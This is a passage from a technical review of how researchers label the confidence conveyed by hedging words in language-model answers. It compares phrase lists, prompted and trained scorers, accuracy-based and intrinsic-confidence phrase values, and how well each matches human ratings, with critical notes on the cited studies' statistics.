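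The filter also removes sentences whose human ratings don't match the intended level. If a model wrote a sentence as "low confidence" but most people rated it 80, most ratings would fall outside the range for that level, and the filter would probably remove the sentence from the test. This may be why the version trained only on intended levels did so well. GPT-5 had no information about the levels, so it lost points whenever it gave a reasonable rating that the filter would have discarded.

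Tao and colleagues acknowledge how much readers differ, saying that both 30% and 70% could be reasonable for "I believe the answer is apple." However, their instructions to the crowdworkers gave example ratings of 60 for a sentence with "I believe", 100 for "There's no doubt" and 30 for "It might have been". The human-trained scorer could learn these conventions from the ratings, but the direct prompt for GPT-5 didn't mention them.

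The second advantage is that 61% of the test sentences were meant to be moderately confident, so a scorer that places this group correctly will have a low error even if it does badly on the rest. If GPT-5 rated all the moderate sentences 15 points too high, this alone would add about 137 to its mean squared error, three quarters of the total. Researchers could correct such a consistent shift by rescaling GPT-5's scores to match a small set of human ratings.

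A scorer that gives every sentence the same number would be a useful baseline. If the human means for the five levels were 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0, a constant score of 65 would have a mean squared error of about 326, plus the variation within levels. That is close to the errors of the weaker prompted models. If the human means are closer together, as the rating of 78 for a flat statement suggests, the constant score would have a lower error.

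The test's mix of sentences also differs from what a labeller sees in practice. Yona and colleagues found no hedges in answers to ordinary prompts, so most sentences would be unhedged statements. These belong to the high-confidence group, which makes up only 4% of the test. A scorer could be wrong by 20 points on every sentence in that group and add only 16 to its mean squared error.

Finally, Tao and colleagues kept the training and test sentences separate, but both sets come from the same 200 questions, four writing models and generation prompt. The sample of 10,000 sentences has an average of 50 per question, and all the sentences for a question give the same answer, except for refusals. A test sentence with "I believe" may therefore have a near-duplicate in the training set. A stricter test would hold out all the sentences from one writing model and all those about some of the questions.

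The researchers then used the scorer on answers from ten models, including answers to two other question sets, NQ-Open and PopQA. But they had no human ratings of those answers, so the results don't show how accurate the scores were. Two earlier projects provide better evidence of how a trained scorer performs on unfamiliar text.

### Certainty in scientific findings

*Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021) trained a scorer on findings from research abstracts and news reports about them. Annotators at a US university, who had an hour of training and several practice rounds, rated how certain each finding sounded on a six-point scale. In the first phase, at least two people rated each finding, and they agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Removing sentences that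 weren't findings left 1,551 findings with certainty ratings.

A scorer should use the whole sentence, because the number of hedges explained only about 30% of the variation in their ratings (a correlation of 0.55). "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" contains no word from their hedge list but was rated only 1.5. Another finding contained four hedges, including "apparent" twice, and was rated 4.0.

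The best scorer used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers. Its predictions had an average correlation with the human ratings of 0.63 on the full test set and 0.57 on a random sample of findings, which reflects the natural mix of certain and uncertain sentences. A model that used only the frequency of each hedge had a correlation of about zero on both. Pei and Jurgens attribute this mainly to the small number of findings in the random sample that contain hedges.

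These correlations can't be compared directly with Tao and colleagues' errors. A scorer that rated every sentence 20 points too high could still have a perfect correlation, but its mean squared error would be 400. A certainty rating on a six-point scale also isn't a probability. People may lower their rating because a finding is vague, as in "approximately 250 individuals", although the vagueness is part of the claim. Pei and Jurgens found that uncertainty about numbers lowered the overall rating only slightly, while uncertainty about whether something is true or will happen lowered it sharply.

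*Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (Dalal, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) applied the scorer outside science reporting, to explanations written by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. For each question, the models wrote one explanation for each of two possible answers. Choosing between them by linguistic certainty alone gave the right answer in 56% to 70% of cases, depending on the model and question set, compared with 50% by chance.

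So the scores contained some useful information about this text. But the test measured whether more certain explanations tended to be correct, and nobody rated how certain they sounded. The method also summed the certainty scores of all the assumptions in an explanation, so the total depends partly on the number of assumptions.

### Assertiveness in five kinds of text

In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) wanted a scorer that would work on more than one kind of text. They collected 800 texts in equal numbers from five sources: persuasive arguments by people and language models, comments from the website of the Canadian newspaper *Globe and Mail*, posts from a Reddit debating forum, arguments by Llama 3 8B about political statements, and Pei and Jurgens's scientific findings. Liu and colleagues later used these texts to check their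 labelling prompt.

Fourteen coders rated assertiveness from 0 to 10, where 0 meant hesitant or non-committal language and 10 meant language that left no room for doubt. The correlation between a coder's ratings and the average rating ranged from 0.50 to 0.81, with a mean of about 0.7. Ghafouri and colleagues then fine-tuned several existing language models, training them further on these ratings.

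Their most informative test held out one source at a time. They trained each model on four sources and measured its error on the fifth:

| Scorer | Persuasive arguments | Scientific findings | Llama 3 arguments | News comments | Reddit posts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and Jurgens's original scorer | 1.91 | 0.83 | 1.56 | 1.92 | 2.31 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.16 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
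| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.42 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 1.85 | 2.14 | 2.05 | 2.06 | 1.79 | 1.98 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, fine-tuned | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Pei and Jurgens's scorer did well on scientific findings, where it had an advantage because it was built on that dataset. On the other four sources, its average error was 1.93, more than twice its error on scientific findings. Fine-tuning it on the new ratings didn't solve the problem, and when Reddit posts were the held-out source, its error rose from 2.31 to 4.26. Length was probably one difficulty, since Pei and Jurgens had limited the input to 60 tokens.

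Fine-tuning GPT-4o reduced its average error by about 15% compared with prompting, but prompting was better on the Reddit posts. In Tao and colleagues' test, where the training and test sentences came from the same source, the trained scorer's error was 72% lower than the best prompted model's. The two studies used different models and texts, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that a trained scorer can lose much of its advantage on text from a different source than its training data.

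Model size also seems to matter. The 11-billion-parameter Llama model had the lowest average error, while the 1-billion-parameter one did worse than prompted GPT-4o on every source. DistilRoBERTa is smaller still. In *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, Tsujimura and Tagade (2025) repeated the test for the 1-billion-parameter model on 645 of the texts and got a similar error, 1.94. They averaged the lowest error reached during training on each held-out source, which may make the model look slightly better than it is.

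The errors in the table are hard to interpret in absolute terms because Ghafouri and colleagues standardised them, so they aren't in squared points on the scale from 0 to 10. If standardising gave the human ratings a variance of 1, always guessing the mean would produce an error of 1, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o would do slightly worse. The table is more reliable for ranking the models than for judging how close their scores are to human judgement.

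### Ratings from the public

Ghafouri and colleagues also compared their fine-tuned GPT-4o with the judgements of 467 people in the United States. The participants rated explanations of why a political statement was true or false. Each explanation came in three versions: the original, one rewritten to be as assertive as possible, and one rewritten to be as unassertive as possible.

Across all versions, the scorer's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the human ratings. The correlation was 0.40 within the original versions, 0.37 within the assertive versions, and only 0.05 within the unassertive versions. Some decline is normal because the texts in each group are more alike. But much of the overall agreement came from distinguishing the three versions, and the scorer could hardly rank the unassertive texts, although a labeller has to make such distinctions between hedged claims.

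Assertiveness may also include more than certainty. Tsujimura and Tagade examined their model's internal activity for the 25 most assertive texts and found two clusters, which they called emotional and logical. Expressions of certainty overlapped with the logical cluster but had little influence on the model's predictions. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and they named the clusters with the help of ChatGPT summaries. Still, a scorer trained on these ratings could give an angry comment a high score for its rhetoric, even if the writer says little about how likely the claims are to be true.

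### From sentence scores to claim labels

A sentence scorer returns one number per sentence, so a splitter would first have to rewrite any sentence with several claims as separate sentences, each with its own hedge. The new sentences would resemble Tao and colleagues' training data, mostly short answers with one claim.

Stated numbers and denials need extra care. The printed training examples contain no percentages, so it would be safer to copy stated numbers with a rule than to run them through the scorer. The models that wrote the training sentences had the correct answer and had to convey it at every level except refusal, so the training data probably includes few sentences that argue against a claim. Because the crowdworkers rated tone, the scorer might give a firm denial a high score when the denied claim needs a low label.

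A single number also doesn't show how much readers disagree. Several of the researchers who built the scorer later returned to prompting in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* to estimate a range of readings instead. A trained scorer could also predict a range, but it would need ratings that preserve the disagreement, including many of the 37,238 that Tao and colleagues discarded.

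## Estimating what a hedge means for the model that wrote it

Phrase lists, prompted labellers and trained scorers are all meant to reproduce how people read a hedge. But a writing model may use hedges differently from people. If it consistently writes "perhaps" when it assigns its answer a high probability, then an answer containing "perhaps" is probably right, even if readers take the word to express doubt. Two groups of researchers have therefore tried to estimate the confidence each phrase indicates from the writing model's own answers.

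### The accuracy of answers with the phrase

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, define the value of a phrase as the accuracy of the answers that contain it. For a phrase $W$, a dataset $D$ and a model $M$, it is

$$\mathrm{Conf}(W, D, M) = \frac{1}{|Q_W|}\sum_{q \in Q_W} \mathbf{1}[M \text{ answers } q \text{ correctly}]$$

where $Q_W$ is the set of questions that the model answered using $W$.

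Their example comes from GPT-4o's answers to StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions such as whether a banana can get a virus. GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" in 31 answers, of which 20 were right, so the phrase is assigned a confidence of 20/31, or 64.5%. A careful reader using Wallsten's list of ten phrases would have assigned it about 85%.

With only 31 answers, the estimate is rough, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 48% to 81%. Liu, Zong and colleagues put the uncertainty at about 23 percentage points in either direction for phrases that occur ten times, 10 points for 50 occurrences and 5 points for 200. These figures match a 95% interval for a phrase that is right about 84% of the time. For a phrase that is right half the time, the uncertainty at ten occurrences is 31 points.

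The researchers tested seven models on seven datasets, with a prompt that asked for one hedge per answer. They calculated each hedge's value on training questions and used it as the confidence label on test questions. The average ECE was 8.17 percentage points when both sets of questions came from the same dataset and 17.73 when they came from different datasets. The models' own stated numbers had an average ECE of 16.60.

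On familiar questions, a model's past accuracy when it used a hedging phrase predicted its accuracy better than the number it stated. This comparison favours the phrases, because the researchers fitted each phrase's value to past accuracy but took the stated numbers at face value. A fairer test would also replace "90%" with the past accuracy of answers that stated 90%.

The values transfer badly because they largely follow the difficulty of the dataset. Across datasets, the correlation between a phrase's value and the model's overall accuracy averaged 0.76. The values also depend on the number of possible answers. Liu, Zong and colleagues expected some phrases to have values near zero, but found a value below 10% in only 4 of 49 combinations of model and dataset. They considered this a serious failure to express uncertainty.

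That seems too harsh. Three of the datasets had yes/no questions, on which a blind guess is right about half the time, and the others offered a short list of options. There is no reason to expect a model that picks the answer it rates most likely to be right less than 10% of the time. Even a phrase that accurately described an answer as a complete guess would have a value of about 0.5 on yes/no questions and 0.2 on questions with five options.

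### Calibrated by construction

Accuracy-based labels have an ECE of exactly 0 on the data that produced them. Suppose a bin contains several phrases, and the model used phrase $w$ in $n_w$ answers, of which $k_w$ were right. Each of those answers has the label $k_w/n_w$, so the average label in the bin is

$$\mathrm{conf}(B) = \frac{\sum_w n_w \cdot (k_w/n_w)}{\sum_w n_w} = \frac{\sum_w k_w}{\sum_w n_w} = \mathrm{acc}(B)$$

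The gap is 0 in every bin, whatever the model wrote. If GPT-4o had written "absolutely certain" in the same 31 answers, the label would still be 64.5% and the ECE would still be 0.

This method is a version of histogram binning, a standard technique that groups predictions and gives each group its observed average outcome. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that a perfect fit to past data doesn't guarantee good calibration on new data. With $K$ groups and $n$ observations, the squared calibration error on new data from the same source is of the order of $K \log(n/K)/n$, so a longer phrase list needs more answers. If every prediction has its own group, the fit is perfect but useless. Rare phrases cause the same problem. If a model writes "unsure" only once and is right, the phrase gets a value of 100%.

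These accuracy-based labels therefore can't be used to test whether a model's wording is calibrated. Such a test compares the confidence a phrase conveys with how often the claims are true, and these labels only measure how often the claims are true. If "fairly certain" conveys 85% confidence and GPT-4o is right 64.5% of the time when it uses the phrase, its wording is miscalibrated by about 20 points, but using 64.5% as the label would make the measured gap zero.

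The labels can still show, through the AUROC, whether a model's phrases separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Marker internal confidence

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan replace accuracy with the model's intrinsic confidence. They define a phrase's marker internal confidence (MIC) as the average intrinsic confidence of the sentences that contain it:

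$$\mathrm{MIC}(E, M, D) = \frac{1}{|S_E|}\sum_{s \in S_E} \mathrm{conf}_M(s)$$

Here $E$ is the phrase, $S_E$ is the set of sentences that contain it in model $M$'s responses to dataset $D$, and $|S_E|$ is the number of those sentences. If a model writes "I think" in three sentences with intrinsic confidences of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.45, the MIC of "I think" is 0.7.

Like Yona and colleagues, Liu and Cohan estimate intrinsic confidence from 20 further responses, but they allow three verdicts. Gemini 2.0 Flash judges whether the sentence is consistent with each response, and its verdict counts as 1 for "yes", 0 for "no" and 0.5 for "not applicable". If 14 verdicts are "yes", 4 are "no" and 2 are "not applicable" because the responses don't address the point, the intrinsic confidence is 15/20, or 0.75.

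This version doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it works even for questions nobody has checked. It also needs fewer examples. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the intrinsic confidence of sentences in which the open model Qwen3-32B wrote "probably" had a reported standard deviation of 0.18. Ten such sentences would give an average accurate to within about 0.11, roughly half the uncertainty of an accuracy-based value from ten answers. However, this version requires 20 extra responses per question. A model can also repeat the same mistake every time, so a high MIC doesn't mean the answers are right.

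Strong expressions of doubt are a problem for the method because Gemini judges the whole sentence, including the hedge. For example, Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade", and the sentence had an intrinsic confidence of 1.0. The model may have been sure of the birthplace, or it may have expressed the same doubt each time. Eikema and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by removing hedges before they compare answers.

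A phrase list might also differ considerably depending on which measure of internal confidence is used to build it. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that Qwen2.5-14B reported with two internal measures, in 16 combinations of task and prompt. Confidence based on token probabilities correlated positively with reported confidence in 15 of them. For a measure based on entropy (how evenly the model spreads probability over the options), the relationship was generally weaker and often ran in the opposite direction.

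### How stable the values are

Liu and Cohan calculated MICs for 13 models on 11 datasets, which covered factual questions, science exams, language understanding and detecting false answers. They extracted the hedges with a prompt that did well in a manual check, then kept phrases that a model used at least ten times. They counted unhedged sentences as a separate phrase.

To test stability, they compared each phrase's MIC from training questions with the intrinsic confidence of every test sentence that contained the phrase. The mean error was 0.08 to 0.16 when the questions came from the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 when they came from different ones. These are some of the results, with the rank correlation showing how well the order of the phrases carries over from one dataset to another:

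| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, different datasets | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

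Some of the error would remain even if every MIC were exactly right. If half the sentences with "likely" have an intrinsic confidence of 0.5 and the other half 0.9, the correct average of 0.7 is still off by 0.2 for every sentence. The increase between the two error columns is therefore more informative about transfer than the errors themselves. By that measure, GPT-5's phrases transfer much worse than Qwen3-32B's. Larger models often did better than smaller ones from the same family, but GPT-5 had the same error across datasets as GPT-5 Nano.

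A small error can also come from a model whose phrases all indicate about the same confidence. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of Gemini 3.1 Pro's phrase values was only 8% of their mean. The spread could be this narrow because the model is nearly always sure of its answers, in which case any phrase would predict its confidence well. Liu and Cohan reject this explanation because intrinsic confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each task. But a range depends only on the two most extreme sentences, so the rest could still be tightly clustered.

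Removing the unhedged sentences lowers the rank correlation for 11 of the 13 models, and the median drops from 0.77 to 0.39. The lower median is closer to the average of 0.21 that Liu, Zong and colleagues found for accuracy-based values, perhaps because their prompt asked for a hedge in every answer.

The values for six of Qwen3-32B's phrases help to explain the drop:

| Phrase | SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | PopQA (factual questions) | HaluEval (detecting false answers) | SelfAware (some unanswerable questions) | SciQ (science exams) |
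|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Presumably | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Apparently | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

On PopQA, the phrases are in the order an English speaker might expect. On SimpleQA, "might" comes first and "probably" third. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.09. Adding unhedged sentences at the top of both would raise it to 0.43 without making the order of the hedges any more consistent. Most of the apparent stability therefore comes from the difference between hedging and not hedging.

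### A phrase list for each model and task

These results make it hard to justify using a single phrase list for each model. For Qwen3-32B, "possibly" on a science exam indicates more confidence than "probably" on a hard factual question. Averaged over all 11 datasets, "probably" has a value of 0.83 and "possibly" 0.68. This difference of 0.15 is much smaller than the amount either phrase varies between datasets. "Probably" ranges from 0.58 on SimpleQA to 0.96 on SciQ, and "possibly" from 0.24 on HaluEval to 0.89 on SelfAware.

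A list would therefore have to be specific to the model and the task. On PopQA, "likely" has a value of 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.63 for Qwen3-32B. Making such a list is practical for a company that uses one model for one kind of question and can test it on a few thousand examples. It is much harder for a general chatbot, because nobody knows in advance how difficult the next question will be, and the provider may replace the model before the list is finished.

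Even with a suitable list, the choice of phrase may add little. On SelfAware, the six values lie between 0.88 and 0.92, so labelling every hedged sentence 0.9 would do almost as well. This constant label is a useful baseline for testing any such list.

Prompting has not solved the problem. Liu and Cohan told four models that they were highly aware of their own confidence, an instruction that had brought hedges closer to their human meanings in earlier work. The phrase values became more concentrated in all four models, and the error on the same dataset rose slightly.

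### The model's reliability and the reader's belief

A value from the model's record predicts how reliable the model is when it uses a phrase, which is useful for a program that sends doubtful answers to a human expert. A human reading instead estimates what the phrase will lead somebody to believe. Only the human reading fits the definition of expressed confidence, which depends on the wording of the response. If labels came from the record, the same sentence would get different labels depending on which model wrote it.

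Readers can learn, to some extent, what a particular model's hedges mean. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people decided whether to rely on an AI system's answers. When the system's phrases were well calibrated, participants started by relying on 94% of the strongly worded answers and 7% of the hedged ones. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% and about 1%. The change was small because participants could already judge most answers correctly from the ordinary meanings of the phrases.

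Participants did worse when Marvin was overconfident. In the first 20 rounds, they relied on 81% of the strongly worded answers, although only 66% of those answers were correct. They also began to rely on hedged answers when they shouldn't have. Participants only had to choose whether to rely on an answer, which is easier to learn than a probability for each phrase. A reader would also have to relearn those probabilities whenever a change of topic altered what the phrases meant.

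Readers' beliefs also depend on factors that a value assigned to a hedging phrase doesn't include. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tested explanations with three levels of uncertainty language and three lengths, and people's confidence in the answers varied with both.

Researchers can use the two kinds of value together by changing the text instead of the label. Wang and colleagues calibrate a writer by learning a map from each phrase to a more suitable one. Based on GPT-4o's record on StrategyQA, such a map might replace "fairly certain" with "likely", which people in the Illinois survey read as 70%. But the map would have to change with the task. To convey Qwen3-32B's intrinsic confidence, it would need to replace "likely" with "almost certain" on SciQ and with "better than even" on SimpleQA.

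## How closely the labels match human judgements

A confidence label should match the probability that people take from the wording, so researchers test labellers by comparing the labellers' scores with human ratings. The scores match the ratings very closely when researchers average them for each hedge, but much less closely for individual answers and whole texts.

### Average scores for each hedge

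Yona and colleagues rewrote 100 answers from their experiments so that each included a hedge from the Illinois survey, such as "highly likely". They compared Gemini Ultra's mean score for each hedge with the middle half of the survey answers. The two generally agreed, but they give no correlation or average error. If they used all 17 phrases from the survey, each mean comes from only about six scores.

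*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* contains a much larger version of this check. Liu and Cohan sampled 110 sentences for each of 16 survey phrases, ten from each of their 11 datasets. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored all 1,760 sentences with the prompt from *MetaFaith*. The mean score for "likely" was 0.71, compared with a survey median of 0.70, and the mean for "highly likely" matched its median of 0.90. Across all 16 phrases, the means differed from the medians by less than 3 percentage points on average.

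Thirteen of the 16 means also fell within the middle half of the survey answers. The other three were too high: "probably not" at 0.33, "about even" at 0.55 and "better than even" at 0.64. This test is stricter for some phrases than for others. The middle half for "improbable" runs from 5% to 22%, so a labeller can be well off the median and still pass. For "about even" it is a single value, so a labeller who deviates from it at all fails.

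Gemini 2.0 Flash's labels for these phrases evidently match human judgements on average, but a calibration study uses the individual labels. Six answers containing "likely" could be labelled 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.70 even though every label is at least 0.1 away from that. Neither check gives the spread of labels for the same phrase.

### Scores for individual answers

Liu and colleagues rewrote 300 answers in the same way and compared each score with the survey mean for its phrase. Their best combination, Gemini 2.0 Flash with their own prompt, had a Pearson correlation of 0.665 with the survey means. Its Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, was 0.643. With Yona and colleagues' original setup, the correlations were 0.210 and 0.063.

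The reported p-value for the last figure, a correlation of 0.063, is 0.03, but with 300 answers it would be about 0.28. Reaching 0.03 would take about 1,200 scores. Whichever number is wrong, the original setup hardly ranked the answers.

To see how accurate averages can go with a weak correlation, take a labeller whose mean score for every hedge equals the human value. Its Pearson correlation with the human values is then

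$$r = \frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_s}$$

where $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the human values across the answers and $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the labeller's scores. If scores for the same hedge vary a lot, $\sigma_s$ grows and the correlation falls, while the averages stay correct.

The correlation also depends on the mix of hedges. If half the answers say "probably" and half say "we believe", the human values are 0.70 and 0.75, and their standard deviation $\sigma_h$ is only 0.025. Suppose a labeller's average score for each phrase matches the human value, and its scores for each phrase have a standard deviation of 0.1. Most people would call this labeller good, but its correlation would be only 0.24.

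With a wide mix of hedges, however, accurate averages limit how low the correlation can be. If all 16 phrases are equally common, the survey medians have a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.325. Scores between 0 and 1 with the same mean have a standard deviation of at most 0.495, which occurs only if every score is 0 or 1. The correlation must therefore be at least about 0.66.

A correlation of 0.210 is far below this limit. A narrow mix of hedges could explain some of the shortfall, but not the difference between the two setups, because both scored the same 300 answers. The original setup probably had wrong averages for some phrases.

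Negative hedges may be one cause of the 0.210 correlation. Half of the 16 phrases, such as "little chance" and "we doubt", express doubt, and a labeller may score them as firm denials. If it gave each of these phrases 1 minus the human value and matched the human values on the rest, the correlation would be about −0.3. Reversing only some of them could produce 0.210. Yona and colleagues' check showed no such problem, but they used Gemini Ultra, which isn't among the seven models that Liu and colleagues list.

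### Whole texts and an error of 0.635

Liu and colleagues also tested their setups on the 800 texts that Ghafouri and colleagues' coders had rated for assertiveness. The same combination did best, with a Pearson correlation of 0.680 (95% interval about 0.64 to 0.72), a Spearman correlation of 0.663 and a mean squared error of 0.635. These results may be slightly optimistic, because Liu and colleagues used the same texts to choose the combination and to report its performance.

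Liu and Cohan, who repeated the test, call the error of 0.635 a standardised error. To standardise a set of ratings, researchers subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, which gives every set a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error can't be on the labels' own scale of 0 to 1, where it would mean a typical label was wrong by 0.8.

The mean squared error between labels $x$ and human ratings $y$ has three parts:

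$$\mathrm{MSE} = (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2 + (\sigma_x - \sigma_y)^2 + 2\sigma_x\sigma_y(1 - r)$$

The first part of the error comes from a difference in the means ($\mu$), the second from a difference in the standard deviations ($\sigma$), and the third from imperfect correlation. Standardising both sets makes the first two parts zero and leaves $2(1 - r)$. For a correlation of 0.680 this gives 0.640, almost exactly the reported error. The reported error therefore gives no information beyond the correlation, and it can't show whether the labels were too high or too low.

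Liu and Cohan's test covers eight labellers, including several newer ones. They report the best of three temperature settings for each. The last column below shows the error that would follow from the Pearson correlation alone:

| Labeller | Pearson | Spearman | Reported error | 2(1 − r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.680 | 0.663 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.649 | 0.528 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
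| GPT-4o | 0.639 | 0.620 | 1.78 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.578 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.617 | 0.475 | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.599 | 0.544 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 0.554 | 0.534 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.514 | 0.544 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Five of the eight errors roughly follow from the correlations. The errors for GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are much larger, so either Liu and Cohan didn't standardise those scores in the same way or the figures contain a mistake. If GPT-4o's error is real, a high correlation doesn't guarantee a small error. GPT-4o has the third-highest correlation, but its error is well above 1, which is the error you would get on standardised ratings by always guessing the average.

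Newer models don't do better in this test. GPT-5 has the second-lowest Pearson correlation, and Gemini 3 Flash has the lowest Spearman correlation. But Liu and colleagues chose the prompt for its results with Gemini 2.0 Flash on these same texts, which favours that model. Liu and Cohan say other prompts didn't substantially change the findings.

### Errors that correlation misses

A labeller's scores can correlate perfectly with human ratings even if they are all too high by the same amount. The same is true if the scores are squeezed into the upper half of the scale, for example 0.6, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 for four claims that people read as 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Both errors matter for calibration, which compares the labels themselves with accuracy.

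*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model's grades for the accuracy of answers can correlate strongly with human grades without matching them. In its hypothetical example, a model grades every answer about 0.3 points lower than people do. The model's correlation with the human grades is 0.95, but its Cohen's kappa, which measures exact agreement beyond chance, is only 0.45.

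One study had 54 models grade 1,994 answers, each also graded by three experts. The grades from 36 models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average grade, but only 27 of those models also agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Grading accuracy is a different task from labelling confidence, so these numbers don't apply to confidence labels, but the same two tests can be used on them.

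Kappa suits grades with a few fixed values. For labels between 0 and 1, the mean difference between label and human rating is simpler and shows the direction of the error. Tao and colleagues' comparison is one of the few that report error on the labels' own scale. It found a typical error of 13.5 points for GPT-5 but doesn't separate a constant shift from scatter.

### The labeller's own beliefs

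A labeller's score for a hedge can also depend on whether the labeller believes the claim. For example, in June 2024 Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines for two similar passages. In one, scientists believed it "probable" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, and in the other, "probable" that early vaccination increases the chances of autism. ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" the first claim, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" for the second.

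To measure this effect, the researchers added statements known to be true or false to their experiment, which had used neutral statements about matters such as bosses' pets. They wrote one true and one false statement for each of 30 easy trivia questions, such as that New York is known as the Big Apple or the Big Orange. They combined these with the same 14 phrases and asked ten models and a new group of 89 people how probable the speaker thought each statement was.

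These are the results for six of the models. The error is the distance in percentage points between the average answer for a phrase and the human average on neutral statements. The agreement score is the average percentage of people in the neutral experiment who gave the same answer:

| Respondent | Error, neutral | Error, facts | Agreement, neutral | Agreement, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 8.91 | 9.35 | 17.6 | 16.7 |
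| Gemini Pro | 4.09 | 7.23 | 25.4 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4 | 4.64 | 3.84 | 24.4 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o | 5.58 | 7.05 | 18.9 | 15.2 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 6.80 | 8.57 | 19.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.56 | 13.73 | 23.6 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.99 | 16.59 | 17.8 | 10.1 |

Agreement fell for all ten models, by an average of 4.3 points, compared with 0.9 for people. The answers also shifted toward the facts, averaging 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones among the six best models. People showed a much smaller gap.

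The gap depends heavily on the phrase. It was 49.5 points for "possible" and about 5.7 for "uncertain", and generally larger for positive phrases like "likely" than for negative ones like "unlikely". "Possible" indicates little about how probable something is, which may leave more room for the model's own opinion.

The effect also appeared when the researchers used the full range of a model's probable answers instead of only the most probable one, with gaps of 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT. On 400 statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models showed a gap, ranging from 5.87 to 17.26 points. The paper describes these gaps as smaller than those in the trivia test, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 7.0 points there, so the direction of the bias is better established than its size.

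A model may give higher answers for true statements than for false ones, and averages for each phrase can hide this bias completely. Answers that are too high for true statements and too low for false ones cancel out. GPT-4's error fell from 4.64 to 3.84 points when the statements concerned facts, even though a paired test found that the bias was significant. The checks by Yona and colleagues and by Liu and Cohan would miss the bias for the same reason.

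This error is particularly bad for a calibration study because it makes the confidence labels depend on whether the claims are true, which is what the study compares them with.

### Telling the labeller to ignore what it knows

Instructing the labeller to judge only the wording, as Yona and colleagues' prompt does, may not remove the bias. Belem and colleagues found the bias even though their prompt went some way towards this. They asked for the probability "from the speaker's perspective" and explained that 0 and 100 stood for what the speaker believed.

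The worked examples in that prompt were not much help. In one, the speaker thought it impossible that the Sun orbits the Earth, and the answer was 0. In the other, the speaker was certain that all metals conduct electricity, and the answer was 100. A model could get both right by judging the facts and ignoring the speaker. However, the answers of the three OpenAI models hardly changed when the researchers varied which examples were true.

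Belem and colleagues didn't test an explicit ban on outside knowledge, which might work better. Yona and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Liu and Cohan didn't separate true answers from false ones in their human checks, so those checks can't show whether the instructions in their prompts work.

A weaker labeller isn't a safe solution either, even if it has less factual knowledge. Agreement fell by 7.7 points on factual statements for Llama 3 8B, the largest drop of the ten models, and by 2.3 points for GPT-4.

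Hiding a claim's content from the labeller may be more effective, because the labeller then can't have an opinion about it. A program could first use the full text to match each hedge to its claim, then replace the content with a placeholder, as in "It is likely that X", before asking for a score. This would lose some information, for example when the content makes clear that "possible" is ironic, so researchers could score both versions and examine the claims where the scores differ.

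### Human raters as a standard

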